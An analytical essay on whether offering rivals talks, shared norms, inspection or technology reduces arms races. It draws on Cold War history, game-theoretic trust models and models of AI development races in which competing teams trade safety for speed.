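# Whether Including a Rival in Shared Norms and Technology Reduces Arms Races

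## What is offered to a rival and how success is judged

States in an arms race sometimes try to slow it by opening talks with their rival, proposing common rules, or offering to share technology. Scholars of international politics have long disagreed about whether such moves ease a race or intensify it, and governments and companies must now decide whether to try them with rivals in artificial intelligence.

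In September 1945, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, American officials argued about what to offer the Soviet Union. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, urged a direct approach to Moscow. He warned that if Washington and London kept the weapon to themselves, the Soviets would respond with "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character". He wanted an arrangement to limit the bomb as an instrument of war and to develop atomic power for peaceful ends. The Cabinet took up the plan on 21 September. According to a history hosted by the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), the discussion centred on whether to share information about the bomb, although Stimson had mainly asked for a negotiation.

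Those are different proposals, and we may learn little about one from evidence about the other. Some definitions help to distinguish them. An arms race is a build-up of some military or strategic capability by two or more rivals, each acting mainly in response to the other. If a state arms instead to satisfy its own generals or to win a domestic quarrel, a foreign offer can do little to change its behaviour. A rival is a party whose gains in that capability the other side sees as a threat, even if the two trade and sign treaties with each other. Engagement is diplomatic contact meant to change a rival's behaviour through talks, inclusion or benefits rather than threats or denial.

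### Five kinds of offer

Offers can be ranked by how much they require the giver to give up. Talks and warning channels, which are lines both sides keep open for emergencies, require the least. The giver uses officials' time, loses some political cover at home, and gives away whatever its delegates reveal by accident. The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

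The next kind of offer is a norm without checks, where each side accepts a rule and takes the other's word that it will comply. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no inspections. A government that signs such a rule gives up almost no freedom of action unless it intends to comply, so the signature alone is weak evidence of good intentions.

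A state that agrees to verified limits caps its forces and lets its rival check compliance, which reveals information about its own military. The Open Skies Treaty illustrates only the checking, because it does not limit weapons. Its members fly unarmed aircraft with standard sensors over each other's territory, and the host may inspect the plane before it takes off.

Safety technology is technology that mainly prevents accidents or unauthorised use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of permissive action links, which are coded locks for nuclear weapons. The United States shared the locks' basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, giving its rival know-how that it could keep.

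Capability technology adds to what the recipient can do, including militarily. American firms that set up joint ventures in China gave the Chinese technology industry a significant boost, most notably in semiconductors. The firms went for markets and engineers, and nobody was trying to calm an arms race, so the example shows how much technology can be transferred but not whether sharing it creates goodwill. It also shows why this offer belongs at the far end of the scale, since a government can leave talks or withdraw from a treaty but cannot take back what another country's engineers have learned.

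Real proposals mix these categories. Stimson's included a mutual halt to bomb work, a promise that nobody would use the weapon unless all three governments agreed, and possibly an exchange of civilian atomic technology. He proposed no inspection. The categories also overlap, especially safety and capability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings to steer an AI model's behaviour. It counts as a safety technique, but it also makes models perform better.

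### The security dilemma

The argument for offering a rival anything starts from the security dilemma, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes as the situation in which the steps one state takes to feel safe make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states seldom have such purely defensive options. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and a navy that size could also raid foreign coasts and cut off foreign colonies. Before the First World War, the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the King that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis judged this half right. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British tended to forget that their own ships could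 already threaten German trade and colonies.

In this account, the main obstacle to cooperation is the fear of being exploited. A state that would gladly cooperate may still arm, because the worst outcome is to hold back while its rival does not. Jervis therefore looked for ways to reduce this fear. Inspection gives warning of cheating, and breaking one large bargain into many small ones limits the loss from any single betrayal. A state can also deliberately make its rival less vulnerable. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both countries would gain if the Soviets protected their missiles against attack.

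Jervis recognized a drawback to that last idea. A rival that is harder to hurt is also harder to coerce, and it may rely on its new protection while pursuing other ventures. He thought that benefits to the rival would help the giver by making cooperation more attractive, but he added in a footnote that they must not increase the rival's power so much that it becomes a greater menace later. Safety technology can often meet that condition, but capability technology is much less likely to, so sharing it has to be justified by some other gain large enough to outweigh the risk.

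### Two models, opposite advice

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis set out two competing accounts of how conflicts grow. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of notes for a course on American foreign policy, summarizes both.

In the spiral model, one state arms or punishes another because it expects the other to back down. Instead, the other becomes frightened or offended, widens its aims, and grows readier to use force. The first state concludes that its action was too mild and takes a stronger one. Two countries with little to quarrel about can come close to war this way. Leaders miss what is happening because they think circumstances forced them to act and assume the other side knows this, so they read its reaction as malice. Jervis gives an example from the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, where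 Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any country which thought the treaty was aimed at it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues.

The deterrence model describes the opposite outcome. One state makes a concession, hoping to satisfy its rival, but the rival concludes that its threats worked and demands more. When the first state finally sets a limit, the rival no longer believes its warnings and exceeds the limit. The first state has misjudged the effect of its concession, and the rival has then misjudged the first state's resolve.

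In the spiral model, an invitation to talks or an offer of technology is a remedy, while in the deterrence model it encourages the rival to press harder. People who accept different models will therefore recommend opposite policies towards the same government, as they did during the Cold War. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argued that the two camps differed over what the Soviet Union wanted, and not really over morality, method or their general view of world politics. Misjudging a rival's aims in either direction can do great harm. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of how they understood the causes of the First World War, and their policy would have suited a Germany that was content with the status quo.

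The MIT OpenCourseWare notes list several tests for deciding which model fits a given rival. They include whether the rival has aims beyond those it declares, whether its claims are legitimate, and how strong it is. Another is whether it sees itself as an aggressor, because a state that knows it is one will assume that others know it too and will read concessions as weakness. The test that bears most directly on technology is whether the things the rival asks for are cumulative, so that each gain makes the next one easier to take. A chip factory may be cumulative, unlike a seat at a conference, and a rival that acquires a factory may raise its aims because it can now achieve more.

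The two models do not cover every rival. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, objected that they overlook states that are both greedy and insecure. Such a state may need both firmness and reassurance (action meant to convince it that nobody intends to exploit it), and a policy built on either model alone provides only one of these. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, also described a state whose fear is real but cannot be soothed by any reasonable gesture. Conciliating it would be as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor, even though its motives are defensive. Engagement therefore requires a rival whose fear the offer can reduce.

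For that reason, it helps to separate fear based on a mistake from fear based on the facts. Another set of lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare uses "spiral model" only for conflicts that feed on misperception, and treats conflicts caused by security competition as a separate, tragic type. Talks may correct a mistaken belief, but if both sides see the danger accurately, talks will probably not remove it, and the two sides will need limits, inspection or some change in the weapons themselves.

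### What "early" can mean

Advocates of engagement usually want the offer to come early, which can mean at least three things: before the rival has the capability, before it has committed money and people to getting it, or before mistrust has hardened.

Stimson touched on all three. He guessed that the Soviets would need between four and twenty years to master production of the bomb, so an offer in September 1945 would have been early in the first sense. He also mentioned evidence that Soviet work might already have begun, which would have made the offer late in the second. The third worried him most. He wrote that relations might be "perhaps irretrievably embittered" if the United States went on negotiating with the weapon on its hip. He cared less about when the Soviets got the bomb than about whether they would by then be willing partners, and he accepted that his approach might help them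 get it a little sooner.

The worry about hardened mistrust has some basis in psychology. Jervis drew on experiments in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the suits and colours reversed. Subjects took longer to recognise the odd cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones, and once they had settled on a guess, further evidence did little to change it. Jervis thought decision-makers behave in much the same way, fitting new information to the image they already hold, though he warned that findings about individuals should be applied to organisations only with great care. If he is right, a friendly gesture is more effective before the rival has formed a fixed image of the other side, because afterwards the rival may see it as a trick.

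Commitment also matters because a weapons programme that has been running for some years employs people and has patrons. Jervis noted that pressure from a military-industrial complex makes cooperation especially hard, even between states that are content with the status quo. This is a reason to start talks early, since they give little away. Transferring technology early can be a much larger concession, because the gap is widest before the rival has the capability.

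### Three outcomes that can move apart

"Reducing an arms race" may refer to the pace of the build-up, the risk of accident, or the risk of war. A single offer can reduce one of these while increasing another, although people often assume that all three rise and fall together.

A lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon makes an accident less likely but may not reduce either side's arsenal. Hardened missiles cost money and add to an arsenal, so they count as more racing when success is judged by the pace of a build-up, yet the analysts who favoured them expected both sides to be safer. Stimson was similarly willing to risk a somewhat faster Soviet bomb for a better chance of an agreement that kept the peace. Conversely, in the deterrence model, a concession may calm a rivalry for a while but make war more likely, because the rival learns to dismiss warnings. A claim that engagement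 "worked" should therefore specify whether it slowed the build-up, made accidents less likely or made war less likely. The pace of a build-up is the easiest of the three to measure, in budgets or weapons counts, but may be the least important. Nuclear accidents and wars between major powers are so rare that a long period without them is weak evidence that any one policy worked.

### Why the record is hard to read

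Even with the outcome fixed, nobody can observe what the rival would have done without the offer. Jervis called the rival's reaction to a different policy a central question about the Cold War, and noted that a full answer would have to consider tougher policies as well as softer ones. He judged that no reasonable American effort would have persuaded Stalin to forgo nuclear weapons. That judgement rests on what historians know of Stalin's character and correspondence, and it may well be correct, but nobody can test it.

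A rival's conduct does not settle what its motives are either, because the same hostile act can come from fear or ambition. Jervis illustrated this with the Cuban missile crisis. At first glance, each superpower only wanted to restrain the other. Later research indicated that Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on the West's position in West Berlin, which makes his motive offensive. But he cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to keep West Germany non-nuclear and support the East German regime, which makes the motive look defensive again.

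Comparisons of many cases suffer from a selection effect, because states mostly make offers where relations already favour or require them. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the sharing of nuclear locks to a benefit that both sides recognised and to the simplicity of early locks, which Americans could explain without exposing weapon secrets. This was an easy case, and a tally of shared technologies will contain mostly easy cases because governments refuse the hard ones, so engagement will look more effective than it is. The bias can also make engagement look less effective, since leaders often seek talks when a crisis has frightened them, and the talks then coincide in the data with danger they did not cause.

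No single method avoids all of these problems. Formal models can show which offers would work on which kind of rival under stated assumptions, but not whether a real government fits those assumptions. In an experiment, the researcher can remove the selection effect by assigning the conciliatory move at random, but the subjects are volunteers playing for small stakes. Statistical studies can find patterns across many countries and decades, though they cannot easily separate the effect of an offer from the reasons for making it. Historical cases can reveal what leaders feared and why they accepted or refused, where archives are open, but what would have happened otherwise remains a matter of judgement.

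## Models of trust between rivals who may arm

Suppose two states must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build a new weapon. The table gives one state's payoffs, which measure how much it likes each result. Its rival has the same preferences.

| | The rival refrains | The rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| The state refrains | 4 | 0 |
| The state arms | 3 | 2 |

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to arm. Each gets 4 if neither arms and 2 if both do. If only one arms, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If p is the chance that the rival refrains, then refraining is worth 4p on average and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Refraining is therefore the better choice only if p is above two-thirds. A government that puts that chance at one-half will arm, even though it would much prefer that neither side did. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Jervis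 used it in 1978 to describe the security dilemma.

If the payoff for arming alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the weapon would let its sole owner dictate terms, arming is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which exceeds 4p at every probability from 0 to 1. Even a state certain that its rival would refrain would arm, because 5 is more than 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust helps. Whether reassurance is worth attempting therefore depends on how much a government would gain from being the only one armed, which outsiders cannot observe directly.

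### Proving good intentions

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled governments that do not know how far they can trust each other. He argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* that such governments can build trust with costly signals, which are acts that an ill-intentioned party would be less willing to take.

Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be benign or hostile, and that benign rivals make a certain concession 90% of the time and hostile ones 30%. Out of 100 possible rivals, 45 of the 50 benign ones and 15 of the 50 hostile ones would concede. Since 45 of the 60 that concede are benign, seeing the concession raises the government's belief that its rival is benign from 50% to 75%. This is above the two-thirds threshold, so if benign rivals refrain from arming and hostile ones arm,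 the government will refrain too. If the rival doesn't concede, the belief falls to 12.5%, because only 5 of the 40 rivals that make no concession are benign. Even a warm gesture leaves the belief at 50% if both types make it equally often.

Initial confidence matters a good deal. A government that begins with only 20% confidence reaches about 43% after the same concession, and it still arms. A second, equally informative concession raises its confidence to 69%. This supports making conciliatory moves in a series, as advocates of graduated unilateral concessions propose, though a hostile state that has decided to fake one concession may well fake the next.

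A hostile state will concede less often than a benign one only if the concession hurts it more, as it might if a country scrapped missiles that were mainly useful for a surprise attack. Suppose a convincing gesture leads the other side to refrain instead of arming. A benign state's payoff rises from 2 to 4, a gain of 2, while a hostile state's rises from 2 to 5, a gain of 3. If the gesture itself lowers both states' payoffs by the same amount, the hostile state will make any gesture that the benign one will. Kydd's central result is a condition of this sort. It holds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

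Yoder and Haynes (2020), who call Kydd's the canonical model of the security dilemma, describe a dispute over whether a signal of the right size usually exists. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, expect competition even between benign states. Their opponents reply that a benign state should always be able to find a signal large enough to be credible but small enough to risk. Such signals can exist in Kydd's model, but how often real governments can find one is an empirical question.

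### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd applied his model to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in Moscow in 1985. *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter on how the superpowers judged each other's intentions, reviews Gorbachev's moves, including early unilateral steps on arms control, the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty), the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and the announcement of large cuts to Soviet conventional forces in Europe. Later he accepted a united Germany inside NATO, which many American experts had assumed no Soviet leader would do. In Kydd's model, a Soviet leader bent on expansion would have been much less likely to make these concessions, so Western governments had reason to revise their opinion of Gorbachev.

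The main alternative explanation for the Soviet retreat is economic weakness. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth put economic constraints at the centre of their chapter in *Cold War Endgame*. If the Soviet Union could no longer afford the competition, a hostile leader might have had to retreat too, and the retreat would then be weak evidence about motives. If hard times raise a hostile rival's chance of conceding from 30% to 80% in the numerical example, the same concession raises the belief that the rival is not hostile only from 50% to about 53%.

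Poverty explains some concessions better than others. A government short of money can cut its army without letting foreign inspectors into its missile plants, yet Gorbachev agreed to inspections. However, Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, report from memoirs and Politburo accounts that the Soviet leadership had by then concluded that the military opposed inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. Gorbachev may therefore have given up less by opening the plants than it appeared from Washington.

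The two explanations could both be right. Economic trouble could explain why Gorbachev wanted out of the race, and the signals could explain why the West came to believe him. Lebow (1999), in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*, accepted the consensus that Gorbachev's policies were the proximate cause of the Cold War's end but thought the near-exclusive focus on them framed the puzzle too narrowly. The case shows that costly concessions can accompany an easing of the race, but not how much they contributed to it, since the economy and the policy changed in the same few years.

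### When free talk can help

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found that talk can matter between rivals who may arm. This is an exception to what a model built on costly signals implies, which is that talk should achieve little because it requires almost no sacrifice. The paper first shows how bad the outcome can be without talk.

In their model, each state knows its own cost of arming but not its rival's, and a very few states have costs so low that they will arm whatever the rival does. Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, that a state loses 10 if it refrains while its rival arms, and that a state gains 0.1 if it alone arms. Only states with costs below 0.1, or 1.25% of the total, are certain to arm. But a state with a cost of 0.2 then arms too, because a 1.25% chance of losing 10 and the likely gain of 0.1 together outweigh its cost. States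 in the same position bring the share that arms to about 2.8%. This increases the risk enough for slightly more reluctant states to arm, and the share rises to 4.7%, then 7.1%. Leaders can reason this way before any state has built anything, and after about fourteen rounds every state arms.

The chain reaches every state if, for every cost c, the share of states with costs below c, multiplied by the loss from being the only one unarmed, is at least c. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. It can fail if states with low costs are rare enough, because fear then stops spreading to more states. Kydd's earlier 1997 model had only two types, "greedy" states and "security seekers", and no such chain could start in it. Security seekers had no reason to arm if greedy states were rare enough.

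Before deciding whether to arm, each side may now send a nonbinding message, "hawk" or "dove". Every state wants its rival not to arm, so each has a reason to send whichever message achieves that. Under the obvious code, the states readier to arm say "hawk" and the rest say "dove". Baliga and Sjöström proved that this code fails and that a race is then certain.

The code that works depends on the states in the middle. These "fairly tough" states would refrain from arming if they were sure the rival would too, but they dislike gambling on it. They therefore say "hawk", which makes a race more likely but removes doubt about what the rival will do. The "normal" states, by far the most numerous, say "dove". The "very tough" states also say "dove", hoping to arm against a trusting opponent. If both sides say "hawk", each can infer that the other is only fairly tough, and neither arms. If one says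 "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", normal states refrain and very tough ones arm. Without the fairly tough states in this group, the chain of fear breaks before it reaches the normal states. If states committed to arming are rare enough, the probability of a race falls from one to nearly zero.

Normal states sometimes end up unarmed against a very tough rival. No system of messages can avert some arms races without this risk, because a state committed to arming will not reveal itself. For talk to work, both sides must interpret the messages in the same way. The model has other equilibria (stable patterns of behaviour) in which both sides ignore the messages, and one in which talk helps but peace follows only about half the time. The gain from arming alone must also be small. Talk is useless in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side is known to prefer arming whatever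 the other does.

Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the types with historical cases. In 1912 the British made what they regard as a sincere friendly approach, and Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany took a hawkish line and the race went on. In 1935 Hitler signed an accord limiting his fleet to 35% of Britain's, which he did not intend to respect. Neither episode tests the model. Baliga and Sjöström also admit that they cannot settle the dispute between the spiral and deterrence models, because they assume that mutual distrust drives the race. It is also hard to imagine two foreign ministries settling on a code in which an exchange of threats leads to peace. The narrower finding that words can matter when both sides mostly fear a misunderstanding probably does apply in practice.

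*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) presents a different model, in which a threatened state can build arms, change its alliances or strike first, as well as give way or stand firm. Here too, an adversary's diplomatic statements can change beliefs about its intentions even if they require no sacrifice, though the change may not be reassuring.

### Inspection and its dangers

Verification can give rivals a reason not to arm even if neither believes in the other's goodwill. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a side that arms alone gets 5. Suppose inspectors have a probability q of detecting a secret programme in time for the other side to arm as well. A side that cheats then gets 2 if it is detected and 5 if it is not, an average of 5 − 3q. When q exceeds one-third, this is less than the 4 that each side gets if both refrain.

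Coe and Vaynman reach a more general version of this result. In their model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was arming, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. Fear of cheating therefore cannot by itself explain why states so rarely agree to limit arms, since a state can let its rival inspect it.

Their explanation is that inspectors see more than they need to check compliance. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would do better to exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by arming against the weaknesses it found. In the example, if the access needed for a one-in-three chance of detection also made an attack worth more than 4 to the inspecting side, the other side could not safely admit inspectors. If deterring cheating takes more transparency than is safe, no deal is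 possible, even between states that would both gain from one.

Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is their starkest case. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security. Inspectors needed to enter the palaces where he lived, and the CIA, which was helping his domestic opponents, had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof of guilt, but a disarmed Iraq that feared a coup would also have obstructed inspectors, so it was weaker evidence than they thought. Coe and Vaynman argue that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off, which is plausible but leaves out Washington's other motives.

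Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would find its forces poorly stocked and that France would then stop relying on British protection. In the talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own soil. It and the Soviet Union settled on narrower inspections, and American engineers devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

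Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it does not mean that the trade-off caused all that spending. They expect the trade-off to ease where satellites or other sensors can replace inspectors, where societies are more open, or where a neutral third party inspects and reports only whether a state is complying. A third party helps only if both sides trust it, and after the CIA's use of the UN inspections in Iraq some governments may not. The trade-off is probably also harsher for small arsenals. Weisiger makes this point about South Asia and the Middle East in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, presumably because a country with few weapons can lose most of them if a rival learns where they are.

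### Why dual-use technology is harder

Technology with both civilian and military uses can make both requirements harder to meet. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) distinguishes two properties of such technology. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it, which determines how much else inspectors will see.

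Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies by how easily military and civilian uses can be told apart and by how widely each technology is spread. Nuclear technology is hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, but it sits in a few isolated facilities. Governments could therefore accept intrusive inspections without exposing the rest of their forces. Warships are spread through navies but are easy to distinguish from freighters, so rivals could limit them without inspectors. Arms control is hardest when a technology is both hard to distinguish and widespread. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and place cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space systems in it. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

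Space technology moved into the dead zone over time, so it is a better test than comparing different weapons. In the 1960s each superpower could tell the other's scientific satellites from a possible bomb in orbit, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned such bombs without providing for inspection. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to wreck it, and armies relied on satellites for many tasks. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The last round failed even as the same two governments worked out elaborate inspections for missiles, so bad relations alone do not explain the failure.

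Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone too. Their reasoning is sound, but it extends the theory beyond their data, which leave out technologies that only enhance other weapons, as much military AI does. A commentary in War on the Rocks describes a partial exception. The large clusters of chips that train advanced AI models are fairly easy to find, because they are industrial installations that draw a great deal of power and depend on a concentrated supply chain. It is much harder to establish whether a cluster is being used for permitted research or military work. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states may do better to agree on rules for using such technologies than for possessing them, although a victim can then respond only after being harmed.

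### What makes an offer work

An offer of talks, rules or technology gives a rival evidence about the sender's intentions, and the evidence is stronger the more the offer would hurt a sender with bad intentions. Sharing safety technology is often weak evidence, because even a hostile government gains if its enemy's missiles cannot go off by accident. Hostile and friendly governments might both share a lock that prevents this, so doing so changes the rival's beliefs only a little, though it may still be well worth doing to prevent accidents. Sharing capability technology is more convincing, because it would strengthen the country that a hostile sender means to fight. But it can also change the recipient's payoffs. A state that would get 3 from arming alone might get 5 with better technology, and it would then no longer have a reason to hold back, even though the sender had proved its good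 faith.

The sender learns about its rival from the answer to its offer. Before treating a refusal as evidence of hostility, a government has to ask whether a frightened but harmless rival would also have refused, as Iraq's obstruction shows. It can test this by offering a less revealing form of inspection, which a state that objected only to exposure has less reason to refuse.

Reassurance works best on a rival that would rather not arm and already has almost enough confidence to refrain. A deeply distrustful rival may need to see several sacrifices, and the state making them must be able to survive if they fail to reassure it. Timing may help. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, according to a summary by the New Books Network, argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. A rival that would arm even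 against a state it fully trusted needs an offer that makes cheating unprofitable, through inspections good enough to catch it in time or a penalty that lowers the payoff from cheating from 5 to below 4.

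## Models of what sharing does to the risk of a technology race

A race to a new technology can end in disaster without any fighting, because a competitor in a hurry may release something dangerous. Models of trust leave out this danger because they cover only whether each side will arm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the danger with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The same reasoning applies to any technology that greatly rewards whoever finishes first and could harm everyone if it goes wrong.

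### Trading safety for speed

In the model, a team's capability measures how quickly it could build the AI if it took no precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner builds the AI, and the winner's safety level is the probability that the project succeeds rather than causing a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

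A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake only by setting its own safety below s − D, so overtaking is worth at most s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is better if s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of D/e, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the laggard to overtake. The risk of disaster is then 1 − D/e, or zero if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with D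 as the gap between the top two.

### When the leader shares its technology

Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the leader is 0.6 ahead. The table shows what happens if the leader shares technology that cuts its lead to 0.2.

| | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharing | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| After sharing, enmity unchanged | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
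| After sharing, enmity falls to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| After sharing, enmity falls to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0% |

Sharing triples the risk if the rival feels no friendlier afterwards, because the leader now has to drop most of its precautions to stay in front. If inclusion also lowers enmity to 0.2, the risk disappears. The risk depends on the ratio of lead to enmity, so enmity must fall at least in proportion to the lead to keep the risk from rising. Here the lead falls by two-thirds, so enmity would also have to fall by two-thirds, to about 0.27, to keep the risk at 25%. Even a fall to 0.5, which would be a considerable diplomatic achievement, would leave the race more than twice as dangerous as before. However, a leader whose lead is larger than its rival's enmity is already fully careful and can give away some of that lead at no extra risk.

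This calculation depends on the laggard's enmity, because the laggard decides whether to overtake. Warmer feelings in the country making the offer do not reduce the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technologies or discoveries, joint projects, and common aims as ways to lower enmity. However, they treat enmity and capability as separate inputs and do not calculate the effect of an act that changes both. In their model, talks that lower enmity without narrowing the lead can only reduce the risk. Sharing capability technology also narrows the lead, so it reduces the risk only if it lowers enmity enough to compensate.

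### What rivals know about each other

Talks and inspections also reveal how far each side has got. Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams with an enmity of 0.8, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum. If the maximum is 1, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all its precautions. If the maximum is 2, dropping them all makes up for only half of the largest gap.

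| What the teams know | Risk if maximum capability is 1 | Risk if maximum capability is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 37.5% | 0% |
| Only their own | 63% | 27% |
| Everyone's | 59% | 35% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would gain them anything. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams gamble by cutting corners. When teams know everyone's capability, the danger comes from close races. Full disclosure is therefore slightly safer than private knowledge of one's own capability in one column of the table and more dangerous in the other.

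Adding competitors usually raises the risk. When the maximum capability is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, going from two teams to five doubles the risk from 37.5% to 75%. Sharing could therefore raise the risk if it turns a weak team into a serious contender, while merging two projects would lower it. The pattern can reverse when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner among many teams is then unlikely to be weak.

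In this model, the state with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the state with the lower score some chance of winning, which shrinks as a parameter called decisiveness rises. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 88% of the time if it is 10. The paper solves its model for the same three states of knowledge.

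In one model, disclosing capabilities has two opposing effects. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners on safety to win. When decisiveness (how much a lead improves the chance of winning) is low, cutting corners gains little even in a close race, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. When decisiveness is high and enmity is strong, a close race becomes very dangerous and secrecy is safer. In simulations, the safer policy switches from disclosure to secrecy at a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins roughly 77% of the time. This favours disclosing capabilities early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and being more careful about disclosure near the end.

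Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the harm secrecy can do. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without proving it, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. That is possible, but the United States kept building after it learned it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Missile counts are also weak evidence of whether either side was neglecting safety, which is the risk in the model.

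Disclosure may matter more where rivals can observe and respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both lose their future profits if AI gets too far ahead of safety and a disaster follows. Mutual restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Openness may therefore be needed to keep both sides from racing, even though it makes a final sprint more dangerous.

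### Safer technology and bolder rivals

Sharing safety technology can raise the risk of disaster, even though it does not directly help the rival win. People sometimes respond to a safer tool by taking more risks with it, which is called risk compensation. Suppose two states each have a powerful system that would cause a disaster in 20% of uses and a weaker one that would do so in 2%. They judge the powerful system too dangerous and use the weaker one. Then one of them shares a safety method that halves the powerful system's risk to 10%. Both decide that it is now worth using, so the risk from each use rises from 2% to 10%.

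If the two states were so hostile that they were already using the powerful system, the same method would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. A method that reduced the risk to 1% would help in either case.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found this pattern in a model where two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Waiting makes later deployment safer, but the rival may win in the meantime. In one example, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. Both states always deploy the most powerful version if each deployment has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can wait until it catches up. Above 20%, the leader can wait too, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only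 the weaker version. The overall risk is therefore lowest when the powerful version is either very safe or very dangerous. These are best-case figures, because Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the safest stable pattern of behaviour.

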